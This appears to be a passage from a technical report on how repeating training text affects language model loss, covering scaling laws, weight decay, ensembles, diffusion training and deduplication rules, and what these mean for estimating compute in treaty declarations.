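This expression depends only on the total number of examples processed, so a repeated example helps as much as a fresh one. The other source of error is random noise in the examples, which limits how precisely a finite sample can determine the weights and leaves an error proportional to 1/U however long training lasts. The two errors become comparable when R is of the order of log U. Up to that point the reuse rate is close to R, and after it the rate levels off at a value proportional to log U. A larger data set can therefore be repeated more times before further passes stop helping.

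In a variant closer to language, a few features are very common and most are rare, as with words. The ceiling rises faster in this variant, as a power of U.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five data sets, from 200 million to 2 billion tokens. They compared the losses with those of a run on 200 billion fresh tokens and recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate had fallen to 75% of R. This was about 5.2 epochs for 1 billion unique tokens, and a tenfold increase in unique tokens added only one or two epochs. Because the model size was constant, the larger data sets also had more unique tokens per parameter (U/N), so the result fits equally well with Chai and Xiong's claim that this ratio is what matters.

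The theory assumes a constant learning rate, which is the size of the steps training takes when adjusting the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate as training proceeds. Yan and colleagues note that the factor log U comes from the constant learning rate, and that with a falling learning rate, the reuse rate in their main case has an upper limit that does not grow with the data. The theory also explains why gains stop, but not why loss rises.

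Yang and colleagues study the rise in a simplified model that computes a fixed set of random features from each input and learns only how to weight them. Suppose a researcher trains many copies on the same examples, each with its own random features. The copies share some of their error because the examples leave part of the pattern undetermined. The rest is variance, the part that differs between copies. During long training, the shared error stays bounded while the variance keeps growing, roughly with the square root of training time.

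If variance causes the late rise in loss, averaging the predictions of several models should reduce the rise, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues found that averaging small language models softened the rise and moved the lowest loss to a later epoch. Four averaged models also reached a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, with the same training budget. Much of the harm in those runs therefore came from errors specific to each model, which a developer may be able to reduce, rather than from a lack of anything more to learn from the text.

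The growth law holds only when the data has no noise and the number of parameters equals the number of examples. When the two numbers differ, the growth eventually stops. The theory gives a plausible mechanism for overfitting in language models but no way to calculate when it will begin.

### Where the results still conflict

The sharpest disagreement concerns tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong find that repeats keep more of their value as this ratio rises. Qin and colleagues find the opposite. In their law, the most that repetition can ever add, as a multiple of the unique data, is proportional to

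(U/N)^−0.42 · N^−0.41

Doubling either the unique tokens per parameter or the model size at a constant ratio therefore lowers the ceiling by about a quarter. They extend the law to larger models and recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger models or more data. Chai and Xiong, by contrast, would expect about ten epochs to work well for a model that sees 300 tokens per parameter. An outsider correcting a declaration for a model trained on a great deal of text would find opposite advice in the two papers.

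This conflict may come from differences in how the studies measured the value of repeats, since differences in what they held fixed do not explain it. Qin and colleagues infer that value by working backwards from a fitted law, whose typical error on repeated runs is about 3.5% of the loss. Training for four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter raises the loss by only about 1%, so small errors in the law can hide the effect. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, the trend disappeared, but it returned when they took the values from measured one-epoch runs.

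That is a reason to prefer the direct measurement, but the training methods also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which keeps parameters close to zero and limits overfitting, whereas Chai and Xiong used none. Direct measurements with tuned weight decay would show whether the trend reverses.

Results on the size of the data set also conflict. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the data set grew. This conflicts with the theory of Yan and colleagues and the sweeps by Chai and Xiong. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest loss, while Yan and colleagues looked for the point at which repeats had lost a quarter of their average value. Yang and colleagues' smallest data sets also held far less than one token per parameter, a range that the other experiments barely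 covered.

It is also unclear how much compute is useful for training on a fixed amount of text. For 500 million unique tokens, the curves fitted by Chai and Xiong reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. On these curves, any further compute makes the model worse. With the same number of unique tokens, however, Lovelace and colleagues still found improvements at 2 × 10^19 FLOP, because they switched to a much larger model and only three epochs. That model was trained on less than one token per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's curves cover only runs with at least five. A high ratio of compute to unique text therefore does not prove that the compute was wasted.

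The limit also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on seven sources. After 16 epochs, loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. Sources with less varied tokens degraded faster, so they relate the difference to entropy, a measure of that variety. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating Wikipedia text twice raised the loss only modestly but heavier repetition raised it substantially, and concludes that no single threshold holds for all kinds of text. Selecting the text carefully does not seem to remove the problem, since Xue and colleagues found that repeating a sample of Wikipedia did about as much damage as repeating a sample of ordinary web pages.

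Even the form of the scaling law is unsettled. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that a formula with separate terms for model size and data describes training on repeated data poorly, because the two interact. Their alternative, SoftQ, combines them in a single term and fits their runs with repeated data substantially better than the Chinchilla formula does.

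### Small models and unstable constants

All these experiments are much smaller than the training runs that compute declarations are meant to cover. The runs by Qin and colleagues, Chai and Xiong, and Lovelace and colleagues each used less than 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of leading models. Their scaling law also does not account for double descent.

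Most of the evidence concerns loss rather than task performance. Chai and Xiong tested no tasks. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of T5-Base on a reading-comprehension test. The version first trained on text repeated for 256 epochs scored 88.1, and the version trained on fresh text scored 90.0.

In the test at 2 × 10^19 FLOP, Lovelace and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from 19 language tasks. The model chosen using the penalty law did best, at 1.34 bits per byte. The model chosen using the effective-data law had better perplexity than the one chosen using Chinchilla, but did slightly worse on the tasks, at 1.40 compared with 1.38. Differences in loss of this size do not reliably show which model will do better on tasks.

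The constants also vary between experiments. In the simplest penalty law, P was 0.023 for the runs by Lovelace and colleagues but 0.0029 when they fitted the same law to the 2023 runs. Chai and Xiong's formula corresponds to a P of about 0.056, assuming four bytes per token. The penalty for the same amount of repetition is therefore about twenty times as large in one experiment as in another.

The best epoch counts also differ. With 206 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong got the lowest loss by training a 185-million-parameter model for four epochs. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by training a 146-million-parameter model for 59 epochs. Both models had roughly one unique token per parameter, so z cannot explain the gap. An outsider can use z to judge which of two similar runs was harmed more by repetition, but estimating the harm also requires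 knowing how the developer trained the model.

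## How do training methods change the cost of repetition?

Two training runs can match in parameters, unique tokens and epochs and still end with different losses. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model for 32 epochs on 100 million unique tokens, once with each of two optimisers, the rules that turn prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The loss was 1.87 bits per byte with Muon and 1.76 with AdamW, an older optimiser. On 3.2 billion fresh tokens, Muon did better, at 1.11 against 1.15 for AdamW. An outsider could not have told from the three counts which of the repeated runs was better, and would have picked the wrong one if they had judged the optimisers by their results on fresh tokens.

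### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it in the same direction. General patterns do this because they occur in many documents. The exact wording of one web page has an effect only when the model trains on that page, and the decay removes much of that effect before the page is repeated. Strong weight decay therefore makes memorising harder, but the model also loses some useful detail.

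Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments at four strengths of weight decay, from the standard 0.1 to 3.0, and left the learning rate and batch size unchanged. They fitted the penalty law separately at each strength. The table below gives the penalty coefficient P and the floor on the loss, E. The last column shows the result of applying the simplest penalty law to eight epochs with one unique token per parameter.

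| Weight decay | P | E | Penalty at eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 | 0.049 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 | 0.006 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty from repetition by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cuts it by a factor of 29. But stronger decay also raises the loss on fresh text at every compute budget, so it helps only when repetition would otherwise raise the loss by more than that.

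Two models with about 370 million parameters were each trained for six epochs on 250 million unique tokens. According to the fitted laws, a weight decay of 1.0 should raise the loss by 0.07 through poorer learning and lower it by 0.12 through a smaller repetition penalty, for a net drop of 0.05. The measured drop was only 0.02, as perplexity fell from 23.4 to 22.9. The two models performed about equally on the 19 language tasks.

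The difference grows when the developer also adjusts the model size and epoch count to suit the weight decay. Two runs used the same 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP each. The first used the recommended settings under the law for standard weight decay, 3 billion parameters and two epochs, and reached a perplexity of 23.1. The second used those for a weight decay of 1.0, 1 billion parameters and six epochs, and reached a better perplexity of 20.3. The second model also did better on the tasks, at 1.36 bits per byte compared with 1.52.

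Lovelace and colleagues also calculated the amount of compute at which a weight decay of 1.0 starts to outperform 0.5. It is 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP with 100 million unique tokens and 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP with 400 million. Strong decay is therefore most useful to a developer with a lot of compute and little text. An outsider would apply the largest discount to that developer's declaration, so the risk of underrating the model is also greatest.

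### Ensembles and distillation

In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how low a loss a developer could reach with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Their baseline used the standard weight decay of 0.1, with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each model size. Its best loss was about 3.75. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

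They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the standard value. The best number of epochs doubled at every size, from 8 to 16 for the two smaller models and from 4 to 8 for the two larger ones. Loss now fell steadily with model size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

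The next step was ensembling, in which the developer trains several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and data order, and averages the scores they assign to each possible next token. Errors peculiar to one model partly cancel out, as in the averaging experiments by Yang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each be enough to get most predictions right, while different models in an ensemble learn different ones. In their experiments, an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

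The combined method uses repetition, strong weight decay, large models and ensembles. Kim and colleagues estimate that it could reach a loss of 3.17, and that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text, or about 1 billion tokens, to match it. No model they trained reached this loss. They estimated it by extending one fitted curve to an infinite number of ensemble members and another to infinitely large members. To match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text, or about 750 million tokens.

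In further experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the combined method again gave the same benefit as having more than five times the data. As the amount of text grows, the fitted curves for the different methods fall at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the advantage would persist with more text. However, each curve has only four points, and the largest data set is tiny compared with those used to train models above the treaty thresholds.

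The gains also appeared on question-answering benchmarks. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by held-out loss alone and ran the three benchmarks only at the end. The best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model trained with standard weight decay.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a student of the same size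 still did much better than the teacher, with a loss of about 3.43.

Distillation makes a declaration harder to interpret. The student and the ordinary model have the same number of parameters and draw on the same 200 million tokens of human text, but their losses differ by 0.21. The student's compute total depends on whether the developer includes the eight teachers' training, and its unique token count depends on how the developer counts the generated text.

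### Predicting hidden words instead of the next one

In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts the same tokens from the same context on every pass over a sentence. Masked diffusion training hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to almost all, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on either side. Each pass hides a different selection, so the hundredth pass can still involve predictions that the model has not made before.

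In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

Prabhudesai and colleagues then fitted the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues to both kinds of model. The constant R*, which sets how slowly repeats lose value, was about 513 for diffusion and 32 for next-token training. (A table in the same paper gives 494 and 31.) A repeated token thus lost about 0.2% of its value per pass under diffusion and 3% under next-token training. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models can repeat text for up to 100 epochs with almost no loss,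 compared with four for next-token models. That comparison relies partly on extending the fitted curves to larger compute budgets.

R* compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, so a high R* does not by itself mean a better model. Diffusion models learn much less from a first pass than next-token models do. At the best size for a single epoch, their loss was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for next-token models. Earlier studies cited by Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion needs up to 16 times as much compute to match next-token training on fresh text.

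Under the fitted laws, the compute at which diffusion catches up grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. It is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million unique tokens and rises about 150-fold with each tenfold increase in U. For a trillion unique tokens, it is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than any limit in the treaty proposals. This last figure may be far off because it extends the fit ten-thousandfold beyond its data, but it gives no reason to expect that diffusion would make up for heavy repetition in a very large run.

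The advantage extended to benchmarks at a somewhat larger scale. A diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters, trained for 130 epochs on 500 million unique tokens, beat the best next-token model on seven of nine benchmarks. It answered 79% of questions on a science test correctly, compared with 68% for the next-token model, but did slightly worse on a test of causal reasoning.

Researchers disagree about why diffusion models have this advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the variety of orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. They first tried to give a 140-million-parameter next-token model some of that variety by hiding part of its input or randomly dropping some of its connections to earlier tokens. Neither change lowered the held-out loss. They then trained a 278-million-parameter model on the text in its normal order and in several scrambled orders.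 Loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 orders it came close to the diffusion model's loss.

Xu and colleagues, however, found that hiding part of the input helps next-token models. They added a second loss to the ordinary training loss, computed on text with randomly masked tokens. In models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered held-out loss as much as having about 1.3 times the unique text would. Scrambling the order is therefore not the only way to get more from repeated text.

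The two tests may conflict because Xu and colleagues added masking to models that already had strong weight decay, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues used the standard 0.1. Masking may be too weak to stop severe overfitting but still useful once weight decay has reduced it. Kim and colleagues similarly criticise recent work on diffusion and other data-saving methods for not using strong regularisation. The next-token models in the diffusion comparison were probably worse than they needed to be, which may explain some of the gap. Weight decay alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference in R*, since raising it to 1.0 increased R* only from 7.8 to 14.0 in the runs by Lovelace and colleagues.

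### Order, source and tokenisation

The order of repeated text can matter more than any of these choices. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens divided into blocks. In the usual order, the model goes through all the blocks and then starts again. In the consecutive order, it processes the first block several times in a row, then the second, and so on. The consecutive order raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the token counts were the same. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

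The consecutive order also hid the usual sign of memorisation, a gap between the loss on unseen text and on training text. After eight epochs, the 511-million-parameter model had a gap of 0.10 bits per byte when trained in the usual order and only 0.005 when trained in the consecutive order, even though the consecutive order produced a worse model. One plausible reason is that this model had largely forgotten the earlier blocks by the end of training. An inspector who measured only this gap could mistake a badly trained model for one that had seen little repetition.

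The loss also depends on how a developer spreads the repeats over the text. In one comparison, two runs used the same number of training tokens and the same number of unique tokens. One run drew half of its training tokens from text used twice, and the other drew a third from a smaller selection used four times. Concentrating the repeats in the smaller selection raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. The effect appeared in all 18 paired comparisons, but it is too small to matter much to an outsider.

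The kind of text makes a larger difference. In their runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong trained every model size on both web pages and computer code. Compared with one epoch, twelve epochs gave a slightly lower loss on web pages but a loss 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher on code, for which the best number of epochs was only about three. This qualifies the suggestion by Muennighoff and colleagues to double a data set with code before repeating it, because the code may stop helping after fewer epochs than the other text.

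Differences within ordinary web text seem to matter much less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a data set filtered for educational content, the penalty coefficient changed by only 5%. An outsider would therefore learn more from the share of code in a data set than from how strictly the developer filtered the web pages.

Developers can also vary the tokens while keeping the text the same. A tokeniser builds words by merging smaller pieces in a fixed order. If it randomly skips some merges, it might split "training" into "train" and "ing" on one pass and into "tra", "in" and "ing" on the next. The model then predicts a slightly different sequence each time, which makes the exact tokens harder to memorise.

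Chai and Xiong tested this on 45-million-parameter models, skipping each merge with 5% probability. The table shows the change in held-out loss compared with ordinary tokenisation.

| Epochs | Change in loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The variation hurts when there is little repetition and helps when there is a lot. With it, loss still rose by 0.054 between 4 and 16 epochs, compared with 0.218 without it. The variation also produced about 5% more tokens from the same text, so the number of tokens seen depends slightly on the method.

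### Fine-tuning on worked examples

After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. For reasoning models, these are often problems with long worked solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that repeating examples at this stage can work better than adding new ones. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, either once on 51,200 worked examples or 128 times on 400 of them, with the same number of parameter updates. The model trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

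In this case, benchmark accuracy improved with more epochs despite the usual signs of overfitting. Loss on the training examples approached zero, and loss on held-out examples rose substantially. In pretraining, fresh text was always at least as good as repeated text. The results seem to conflict, but they differ because the training had to achieve different things.

Much of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. They could use up to 30,000 tokens per answer, but many kept reasoning and never gave a result. The following GPQA figures come from runs with equal numbers of updates.

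| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 41% |

The share of finished answers tripled, while accuracy among them hardly changed. This suggests that the repeated examples mainly taught the model how to finish a solution, which may take only a few hundred examples. The model's reasoning may still have changed, because a model that finishes nearly every answer also finishes the harder ones.

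Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining, but they leave the cause as an open problem. Two further results fit this suggestion. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which would be surprising if the model were mainly learning new facts or methods from them. Gains also levelled off once the model could reproduce nearly every token of its training examples.

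More repetition did not always raise scores. The average score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128, still above the 8% from a single epoch on the full set. Developers already repeat fine-tuning data. The paper lists two epochs for the official Olmo 3 release, two to three for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for the reasoning model LIMO.

This kind of repetition adds little to a compute total. The examples were at most 10,000 tokens long, so 51,200 of them total at most about 500 million tokens, or roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is 0.2% of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. If a developer reported one epoch count for all stages together, a reader might discount repetition that had improved the model, as if it were repetition in pretraining.

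### Applying one discount to every developer

The effective-data law gives a rough estimate of how wrong a fixed discount could be. The last three columns of the table show the effective data for the same epoch counts, as multiples of the unique data, using the R* fitted to each training method.

| Runs | Method | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
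| Lovelace and colleagues | Next-token, weight decay 1.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 31.9 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Diffusion | 513 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 38.6 |

The comparison is fairest within each pair of rows, because the two teams used different data, model sizes and versions of the law. The runs by Lovelace and colleagues also stopped at 16 epochs, and the law cannot represent rising loss. Even so, the choice of method makes little difference at four epochs. At 40 epochs, stronger weight decay alone raises the estimated value of the data by about 60%.

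A fixed discount fitted to standard training is more likely to underrate a skilled developer's model than to overrate it, especially when the developer has a strong reason to get more out of limited text. The methods that get more out of repeats are public, and most of them need no additional data. The discount would overrate the model if the developer wasted compute through consecutive replay or weak regularisation. But these mistakes raise held-out loss, which any competent developer monitors, so they should be rare in large and expensive runs.

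A state that fears underestimating a rival should base its estimate on the best training method the rival could plausibly have used. This makes almost no difference if the rival trained for a few epochs, but for dozens of epochs it means applying a much smaller discount to repeated tokens than the standard one, or none at all.

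## What counts as a unique token?

Correcting for repetition requires the number of unique tokens, which depends on the rule for deciding when two pieces of text are the same. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of the web. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens. One method of removing duplicates then reduced these to 20 trillion, and another reduced them to 4 trillion. A developer who trained once on the 20 trillion tokens could truthfully report one epoch using the first method's count of unique tokens, or an average of about five using the second's.

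### Copies, near-copies and repeated passages

The simplest rule treats two documents as duplicates only if they are identical. A program computes a hash of each document, a short number derived from the whole text, and keeps one document per hash. This alone can remove most of a web collection, because crawlers repeatedly revisit the same pages. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, exact matching cut the web text from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

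Exact matching misses duplicates such as a news article that appears on two sites with different menus. Developers commonly use MinHash to catch these near-copies. It estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. Penedo and colleagues used a version with the following steps.

1. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
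2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their runs, and the two minima agree only if it comes from a shared run. The chance that they agree is therefore s.
3. The program does this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
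4. The program gathers duplicates into clusters and keeps one random document from each. If A and B both match C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.

The chance that the program treats two documents as duplicates is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The probability that two documents are flagged as duplicates is 56% at a similarity of 0.70, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.80, so it rises gradually around the nominal threshold of 75%. RefinedWeb, an earlier web collection, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which gives probabilities of 30%, 76% and over 99% at the same similarities. That cut-off is sharper, but it takes far more computation and storage.

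The length of the runs also affects which documents count as unique. Suppose a document has 104 words and a copy differs by one word in the middle. Their similarity is 94% with runs of three words, the length used in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), but 75% with runs of 13 words. With a threshold of 80%, the copy would count as a duplicate with three-word runs but as unique with 13-word runs. With five-word runs, changing ten well-separated words lowers the similarity to 33%. MinHash would then miss the pair more than 99% of the time, so the lightly rewritten copy would count as unique.

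Different documents can share long passages, such as licences and cookie notices. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a rule that removes matching passages of more than 50 tokens. The rule in *Olmo 3* applies to passages of at least 500 bytes and keeps at least one copy of each. It removed another 14% of the text, but hardly any whole documents, after near-duplicate matching had left 9.8 billion documents. This would lower a count of unique tokens by about a seventh and barely change a count of unique documents.

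### One collection, seven counts

The table shows how many tokens Penedo and colleagues had left under different rules. They applied the last four rules to the 20 trillion tokens that remained after MinHash within each crawl.

| Rule | Scope | Tokens left (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | None | 36 |
| MinHash | Within each crawl | 20 |
| MinHash | Across all crawls | 4 |
| One document per web address | Across all crawls | 5.6 |
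| One copy of each line | Across all crawls | 4.4 |
| One copy of each three-line passage | Across all crawls | 3.7 |
| One copy of each line of ten or more words, without very short documents | Across all crawls | 2.9 |

Applying MinHash across the whole collection instead of within each crawl reduces the count by a factor of five at the same threshold. Much of the overlap comes from unchanged pages that the crawler visited repeatedly.

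According to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), standard MinHash software ran out of memory on a collection of over a trillion tokens, and an improved version still needed 1.4 terabytes at its peak. To save memory, many developers deduplicate each source separately, or split the collection into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each one. If a document has one copy in each of 16 shards, all 16 copies can remain.

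In *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers ran MinHash across whole collections that had already been deduplicated. It removed nothing from the official release of RefinedWeb, but it removed 45% of the documents in a rebuilt version that the researchers had deduplicated in 16 shards. Collections deduplicated with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already processed, also still contained many near-copies.

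*Nemotron-CC* (2024) gives similar estimates in tokens. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, holds 1.3 trillion tokens, but only about 0.2 trillion remain after near-duplicates are removed across the whole collection. The main DataComp-LM collection shrinks from 3.8 trillion to 1.0 trillion. By this count, one pass over FineWeb-Edu is equivalent to an average of about six passes over its unique text.

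### The damage from hidden duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) made an influential case for removing duplicates. *Olmo 3* cites it for the finding that deduplication generally lets a model learn more per token. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating a small fraction of the data at certain frequencies could severely degrade a model. The damage was especially large in induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

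Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured this kind of damage in compute. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In every run with repeated data, 90% of the training tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from a smaller pool. At each model size and training length, they kept total compute the same and varied the pool's size and how many times the model went through it.

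Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the smallest model, it peaked at about 1,400 repeats of a pool of some 50,000 tokens, and for the largest, at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise a tiny pool with little of its capacity and cannot memorise a very large one, but can memorise a pool in between by using much of its capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so it is not specific to language models.

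At their worst points, the runs had losses 1.0% to 4.2% above those of runs without repetition. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in compute. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the worst 344-million-parameter run did only as well as a run without repetition that used 67% of its compute. For the smallest model, the figure was 81%.

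A reader of a declaration could not detect this from an average epoch count. In that worst run of the largest model, the ratio of tokens seen to unique tokens was only 1.11. A reader who assumed that the whole data set was repeated 1.11 times would expect almost no harm, yet the run wasted a third of its compute. Readers would need to know how the repeats were distributed as well as how many there were.

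The exact size of the loss is uncertain because converting loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to six runs. How the worst case changes in much larger models is also unclear. The fitted number of repeats at the peak is almost inversely proportional to model size, and extending the fit to 7 billion parameters gives about eight repeats, which ordinary web duplicates could easily reach. But for still larger models the formula gives less than one repeat, which makes no sense, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale.

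### Repeating a chosen part of the data

Developers also repeat some sources deliberately, usually far fewer than 100 times. Chai and Xiong tested this with 45-million-parameter models on web pages, code and books. Let f be the share of training tokens that comes from the repeated subset, R_s the number of times the model sees that subset, and U_s the subset's unique tokens. Compared with all-fresh training, the excess loss followed

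excess loss ∝ f^1.63 · z_s^0.53, where z_s = (R_s − 1)·N/U_s

If z_s stays the same, doubling the repeated share triples the penalty. But a developer who doubles the share without changing the number of repeats also doubles the size of the subset, which lowers z_s. The penalty then rises by a factor of about 2.1.

The formula for repeating a whole data set does not work when only a subset is repeated. When Chai and Xiong applied it to the subset and multiplied the result by f, it overstated the measured effect about fourfold. Applying it to the average epoch count understates the effect. In one set of runs, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times, which gave an average of 1.8 epochs over the whole data set. By the formula, training on all the data for 1.8 epochs should raise the loss by about 0.002 bits per byte, but the measured increase on web pages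 was 0.032 for a model with 45 million parameters and 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion.

A subset of the training data can be repeated more times when it supplies a smaller share of the training tokens. For web pages, Chai and Xiong estimated how many times a model could see the subset before loss rose by 0.01 bits per byte. Their fit gives about 3 times when the subset supplies all the training tokens, 5 times when it supplies half and 20 times when it supplies a tenth.

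*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) examines a common reason for such repetition, a shortage of one kind of text. Its more than 2,000 training runs mixed a small target source with practically unlimited general text. In the main experiments, the target was German and the general text was English. The number of repeats that gave the lowest loss on German grew with training length and reached 15 to 20.

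Repeated German at that rate is still not as good as fresh German. Sedova and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed amount of German text, whereas Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with fresh text of the same kind. The German experiments also measured success by loss on German alone. A developer can thus have good reason to repeat a scarce source 20 times while barely changing the average number of epochs for the whole mixture. For example, the best share of German was 1.9% in one case with 50 million unique German tokens and a 539-million-parameter model. At that share, even 20 passes over the German text would raise the average from 1 to only about 1.02 epochs.

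The harm from repetition may also be limited to the repeated source. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* found that replacing fresh high-quality text with repeats had little effect on loss for text from outside the training sources. Repeating mathematical text did fairly little harm in these experiments, unlike repeating Wikipedia text. A test of general ability could therefore miss damage in a particular subject.

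Adding text of slightly lower quality can work better than repeating a small amount of the best text. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web collection by quality, about 26 million tokens, with the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture using the top 10% had a loss of 2.33 on the target text, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

### When stricter deduplication makes a model worse

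Removing more duplicates does not always improve results, however, and the FineWeb experiments are the clearest evidence of this. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version of their collection. The version deduplicated across all crawls did little better on benchmarks than the version with no deduplication. The version deduplicated within each crawl did much better and matched RefinedWeb. The other four rules in the table above removed further duplicates from that better version, and all four made the results worse.

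To find out why, the researchers examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplication across all crawls had removed about 90% of its text because matching documents appeared in later crawls. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Useful pages may be more likely to stay online or be copied, so keeping only old pages with no later match can select for low-quality text.

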